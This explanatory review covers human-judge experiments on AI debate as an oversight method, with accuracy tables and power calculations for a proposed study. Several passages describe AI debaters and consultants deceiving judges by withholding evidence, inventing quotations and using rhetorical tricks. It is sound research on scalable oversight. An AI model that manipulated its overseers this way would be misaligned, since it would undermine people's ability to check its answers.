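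The judges came from Mechanical Turk. They needed at least 5,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate to take a short reading test. Of the 400 people who took it, 249 passed and 194 went on to judge. (A separate pilot group of 57 had passed a harder test, which included a 3,500-word passage and a round of timed judging.)

Judges could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked. They then had 90 seconds with the full story and any quotations or arguments, followed by 30 seconds to settle on an answer. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each correct answer, or about $16.40 an hour at 65% accuracy. They learned immediately whether they were right. About a tenth of the questions were attention checks with obvious answers, and the researchers stopped giving work to the 6.2% of judges who scored below 60% on these.

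Each judge worked in three conditions in a counterbalanced order, without seeing the same question twice. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, split by which readers of the original dataset the wrong option had tempted:

| Readers tempted by the wrong option | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried and unhurried | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
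| Hurried only | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Unhurried only | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |

The quotations helped, but accuracy was slightly lower when judges also had the arguments. Of 91 judges surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Judges who said they read the quotations were more accurate than those who didn't, while reading the arguments made no significant difference.

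These crowdworkers gained experience as they judged. The published dataset covers 1,472 questions, and three people judged each question in each condition. That makes at least 13,200 verdicts, or about 68 per judge, compared with about 22 sessions per participant in the later university study. Among people who completed at least 50 tasks in a condition, accuracy rose by about four percentage points between the first ten tasks and the last ten. The gain was similar in all three conditions, so practice did not change which format had the highest accuracy.

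### Selected freelancers with five minutes

The group next added a round of counter-arguments, because real debaters answer each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) also replaced the crowdworkers with freelancers from Upwork. They received 144 applications, each with a short persuasive story about the applicant's favourite fruit. They rated 56 applicants as strong and hired 32, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors.

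All 32 took part in a pilot and learned their accuracy only a few days after finishing. The researchers kept the 16 who had performed best. In the main task, these judges had up to five minutes to give a verdict using the story, quotations and opening arguments, and up to five more to give a second verdict after seeing the counter-arguments. A comparison condition had the quotations without arguments. After the second verdict on each question, judges saw the bonus they had earned, so they knew whether they had been right.

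Judges answered on a seven-point slider, where the midpoint meant abstaining. At first, they gained 60 cents for a fully confident correct answer, lost 60 cents for a fully confident wrong one and received 15 cents for abstaining. The researchers wanted judges to abstain unless they were at least 60% sure, but judges were more confident than expected. Some said they disliked looking indecisive. The researchers then raised the payment for abstaining to 20 cents, cut the reward for confident correct answers to 45 cents and told judges to abstain unless at least 75% sure.

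The table shows the final verdicts as percentages. The last column leaves out abstentions:

| Bonuses | Arguments shown? | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 81.0 |
| Original | Yes | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 | 77.7 |
| Revised | No | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 | 83.0 |
| Revised | Yes | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 82.9 |

The arguments had no significant effect on accuracy under either set of bonuses, and counter-arguments did not help either. Under the revised bonuses, the share of correct answers rose by 4.1 points between the first and second verdicts when judges saw arguments, compared with 3.4 points when they were only shown the quotations again.

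The small disadvantage of arguments disappeared in the later rounds. The new bonuses may have made judges more careful, or they may have learned with practice to resist misleading arguments. All the judges switched to the new bonuses at the same time, so the study can't separate these explanations. The sample was also small. Based on the reported degrees of freedom, the main analysis seems to have included only 13 judges.

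The freelancers had passed two rounds of selection, practised in a pilot and received feedback on every question, yet debate helped them no more than it had helped the crowdworkers. This makes it harder to attribute debate's later success to the use of trained repeat judges.

### What else changed

The university study by Michael and colleagues and the study of AI debaters by Khan and colleagues changed much more than the judges:

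| | Single-turn study | Two-turn study | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could judges open the story? | Yes, for 90 seconds | Yes, for up to five minutes per verdict | No | No |
| Rounds of argument | 1 | 2 | 2.7 on average | 3 |
| Could judges ask questions? | No | No | Yes | In some sessions |
| Feedback after each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, except in training |
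| What debate had to beat | Quotations without arguments | Quotations without arguments | Consultancy | Consultancy |

The last row probably matters most. In both 2022 studies, the comparison group saw the quotations that the writers had selected, so debate got no credit for finding evidence and could improve accuracy only if the arguments helped judges interpret it. In the single-turn study, the full package of quotations and arguments lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 4.6 points compared with quotations alone, but raised it by 1.0 to 5.2 points compared with the story alone. Whether debate appeared to help therefore depended on the comparison, even with the same crowdworkers judging the same material.

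Consultancy is easier to beat because half the consultants defend a wrong answer and nobody contradicts them. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong in the university study, the judge missed key evidence that a dishonest consultant had withheld. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues gave judges the quotations from both sides without the arguments, and their judges might have done nearly as well that way.

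Access to the story also matters, because a good debate can tell judges much more than they could find out alone when the debaters control the evidence. The 2022 judges could search the text themselves, whereas the university judges saw only what the debaters showed them. Debates between people revealed an average of only 3.5% of the story.

Other explanations are weaker. Live questioning doesn't seem essential, since Khan and colleagues' judges were equally accurate whether they questioned the AI debaters or read a finished transcript. More time alone doesn't explain the difference. In the single-turn pilot, raising the limit from 60 seconds to 90 or 120 had little effect, and arguments didn't help the freelancers even when they had five minutes. An extra round didn't help them either, although three rounds of real exchange might do more than one argument and one reply by different writers.

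Software that marks quotations as genuine could help judges who can't open the story, because debaters could otherwise invent evidence. It would help the judges of 2022 less, because they could click on a quotation and see it in context. None of these experiments compared how human judges do with verified and unverified quotations, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### The same judges with different debaters

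The quality of the arguments can change a result even when the judges stay the same. The university judges did better in debates than in consultancies when people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. GPT-4 was particularly poor at supplying evidence. Two GPT-4 debaters averaged 127 characters of new quotations per round between them, compared with 362 for two people, and more than a third of the text GPT-4 quoted had already appeared in the same debate.

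Weak writing is a less convincing explanation for the failures in 2022. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments from the two-turn study on a ten-point scale, and the averages ranged from 7.1 to 7.9. They judged that 90% of counter-arguments for the right answer and 85% of those for the wrong answer clearly responded to the opposing argument. But they were rating material from their own study, and a well-written argument doesn't necessarily contain the evidence a judge needs.

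In 2024, another project at New York University showed how much an experiment depends on its debaters. The researchers hired five people without programming experience to judge which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. These people already knew how to judge debates from working on Khan and colleagues' experiments. They could search the web but visited less than one site per session on average.

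The researchers ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies, then abandoned the project. On easy questions, the models could not argue well enough for wrong answers. On harder ones, the models made too many mistakes whichever answer they defended. Both sides received the same instructions because separate instructions in earlier trials had made right and wrong arguments noticeably different in style or formatting. Judges did so well in consultancies that the pilots could not test whether debate protects people from a capable deceiver, so the researchers did not count the outcome as evidence against debate.

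Experienced judges could not fix that experiment, and newer models don't automatically solve the problem. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 and required each debater to keep its reasoning consistent with its assigned side. They feared that without this rule, models trained to be truthful would gradually come to argue for the same position in different words.

### Similar gains from very different judges

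Khan and colleagues used vetted and trained platform workers, who fall between crowdworkers and university employees. These judges made mistakes in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. University judges also made about ten percentage points fewer mistakes with debate when humans did the arguing.

Comparing more studies suggests that the baseline predicts the result better than the type of judge does:

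| Study | Judges | Baseline | Debate accuracy | Baseline accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Tested crowdworkers | Quotations | 71.7% | 73.3% | −1.6 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Selected freelancers | Quotations | 77.7% | 81.0% | −3.3 |
| Carro and colleagues | One-time Prolific users | Consultancy | 57.6% | 48.8% | +8.9 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Screened Prolific users | Consultancy | 70.1% | 60.0% | +10.1 |
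| Khan and colleagues | Vetted, trained platform workers | Consultancy | 88% | 78% | +10 |
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | University employees | Consultancy | 84% | 74% | +10 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 experts | University employees | Consultancy | 78% | 80% | −2 |

(The single-turn row covers questions whose wrong option had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers, about half of the total. The two-turn row covers the original bonuses and leaves out abstentions.)

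Debate improved accuracy over consultancy by about as much for people who had never judged a debate as for people who had practised for months, although the novices were far less accurate overall. This similarity may be partly due to chance. The percentages that Carro and colleagues report are consistent with groups of 92 debate judges and 80 consultancy judges. With groups that small, the 8.9-point difference between them has a standard error of about 7.6 points, so the true difference could easily be zero or twice as large.

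*Confirmation bias* also fits the pattern. Half of its 192 Prolific users read arguments for both answers before questioning an AI system, and the other half questioned it without reading them. The arguments gave no overall advantage, but they helped when the system's own answer was wrong. The comparison group wasn't questioning a consultant with a 50% chance of being wrong, so the arguments had a harder baseline to beat.

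Newcomers can still do very badly in debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 Prolific users each judged one AI debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. They earned $4.50, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. They were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second, which is close to chance overall. Speaking order may not have caused this gap, because the researchers used only four stories and kept the same order in every version of each story.

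In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Across these devices, verdicts shifted by 8.6 points towards the side using them. Afterwards, 88 judges correctly identified the manipulated side, and 48% of them had voted for it, compared with 63% of the other judges. Training people to recognise these devices might therefore help, but judges who already doubted a side may simply have been more likely to call it biased. Liu and colleagues had no consultancy condition, and without experienced judges they could not test whether practice protects people from these devices.

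### Studies that varied the judges directly

Recent experiments have compared judges within one study, but mostly by their beliefs, as Carro and colleagues and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* did. Judging experience could easily affect debates differently than beliefs do.

Experience made a large difference in another task, telling AI-written articles from human ones. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), only the one annotator among the first five who used language models daily achieved high accuracy. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, requiring at least 54 correct answers out of 60, a score that someone guessing at even odds would almost never reach. But recognising a model's writing is different from checking whether its answer is correct, and the researchers had chosen the most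 successful people.

No published verification experiment seems to have randomly assigned judges to practise or remain new and then compared formats. The nearest evidence is how results changed within studies, and it is mixed. In the single-turn study, practice raised the crowdworkers' accuracy by about the same amount in every condition. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, quotations helped judges in an early wave but not the more experienced judges in the last wave.

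### An experiment that separates judge from format

A crossed design would compare two formats among new and practised judges. The researcher should recruit everyone the same way and randomly assign them to three groups. One group practises with outcome feedback, another practises without it, and the third takes the test without practice.

Everyone then judges new questions from the same finished transcripts, without feedback. The formats could be a full debate and the same debate reduced to its quotations. Adding a consultancy condition would show whether the choice of baseline changes the conclusion. A final set of answers from an unfamiliar AI system would test whether the benefits of practice carry over.

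Newcomers can give only a few verdicts before they gain experience, so the researcher needs many newcomers. Each should ideally assess only one format, while practised judges can assess both.

This design isolates the effect of practice, but university debaters and crowdworkers also differ in education and motivation. To study those differences, researchers would have to recruit from both groups and randomly assign formats within each. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar design for comparing ways of reviewing AI answers, with random assignment within groups of equal expertise, matched claims and the same total time for every format. They would also record each person's checks, which could show whether experts and novices reach the same verdict in different ways.

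### How many verdicts this would take

The quantity of interest is the difference between two format effects:

(debate − baseline, practised judges) − (debate − baseline, new judges)

Suppose debate raises practised judges' accuracy by 10 percentage points and new judges' accuracy by 5. The estimate of the 5-point difference between these gains depends on four percentages, each with its own random error, so it is much less precise than the estimate of either gain.

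If accuracy is about *p* in all four cells and each cell has *n* independent verdicts, the variance of the estimate is 4*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs:

*n* = 4*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

With 75% accuracy and a 5-point difference, this gives 4 × 0.1875 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0025, or about 2,350 verdicts per cell and 9,400 in total. Detecting a 5-point difference between two formats with one group of judges would take only about 1,180 verdicts per format. Adding a second group to test whether the effects differ therefore quadruples the total.

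The number rises further because some judges are better than others, so verdicts from the same person are not independent. The usual correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of verdicts per judge in a cell and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 6 points, *ρ* is 0.06² ÷ 0.1875, or about 0.019. With 50 verdicts per judge, the researcher would need about 4,600 verdicts per cell. With newcomers giving five each, the researcher would need only about 2,530, but would have to recruit roughly 500 people for each format.

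Having practised judges assess both formats reduces this problem, because a generally good judge raises both percentages and the advantage largely cancels out. Differences in how much each judge benefits from debate remain. The researcher also needs many questions, since even thousands of verdicts on four detective stories would be weak evidence about other stories.

Most published experiments were too small for this purpose. The table shows the smallest difference between format effects that each could detect with 80% power if its researchers had collected equally many verdicts from a second type of judge. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, which already had two types, it uses the actual groups. All the figures assume 75% accuracy and independent verdicts, so the real limits would usually be higher:

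| Study | Approximate verdicts per cell | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | 92 debates, 80 consultancies | 26 points |
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 154 debates, 96 consultancies | 22 points |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 224 | 16 points |
| Khan and colleagues | 476 | 11 points |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 4,400 | 4 points |

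Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed 200 people to test for a possible interaction between format and prior belief, assuming a "medium" effect. For yes-or-no verdicts near 50% accuracy, a medium effect means that the gap between the two belief groups typically differs from its average across formats by about 25 percentage points, so their calculation suits a search for very large differences.

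A precise experiment takes many hours of judging when the transcripts are long. Sessions in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* lasted about 11 minutes, so 9,400 of them would take about 1,720 hours, not counting practice. Khan and colleagues' whole study used over a thousand hours of judging. With short maths solutions that take 45 seconds each to judge, 9,400 verdicts would take under 120 hours. OpenAI's main campaign collected more than 9,400 verdicts.

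Testing the strong claim that debate helps trained judges but not crowdworkers would require far fewer verdicts. If debate raises accuracy by 10 points for trained judges and lowers it by 2 for crowdworkers, the difference to detect is 12 points. That takes about 410 independent verdicts in each of the four cells, or 300 hours of judging in total at 11 minutes per verdict.
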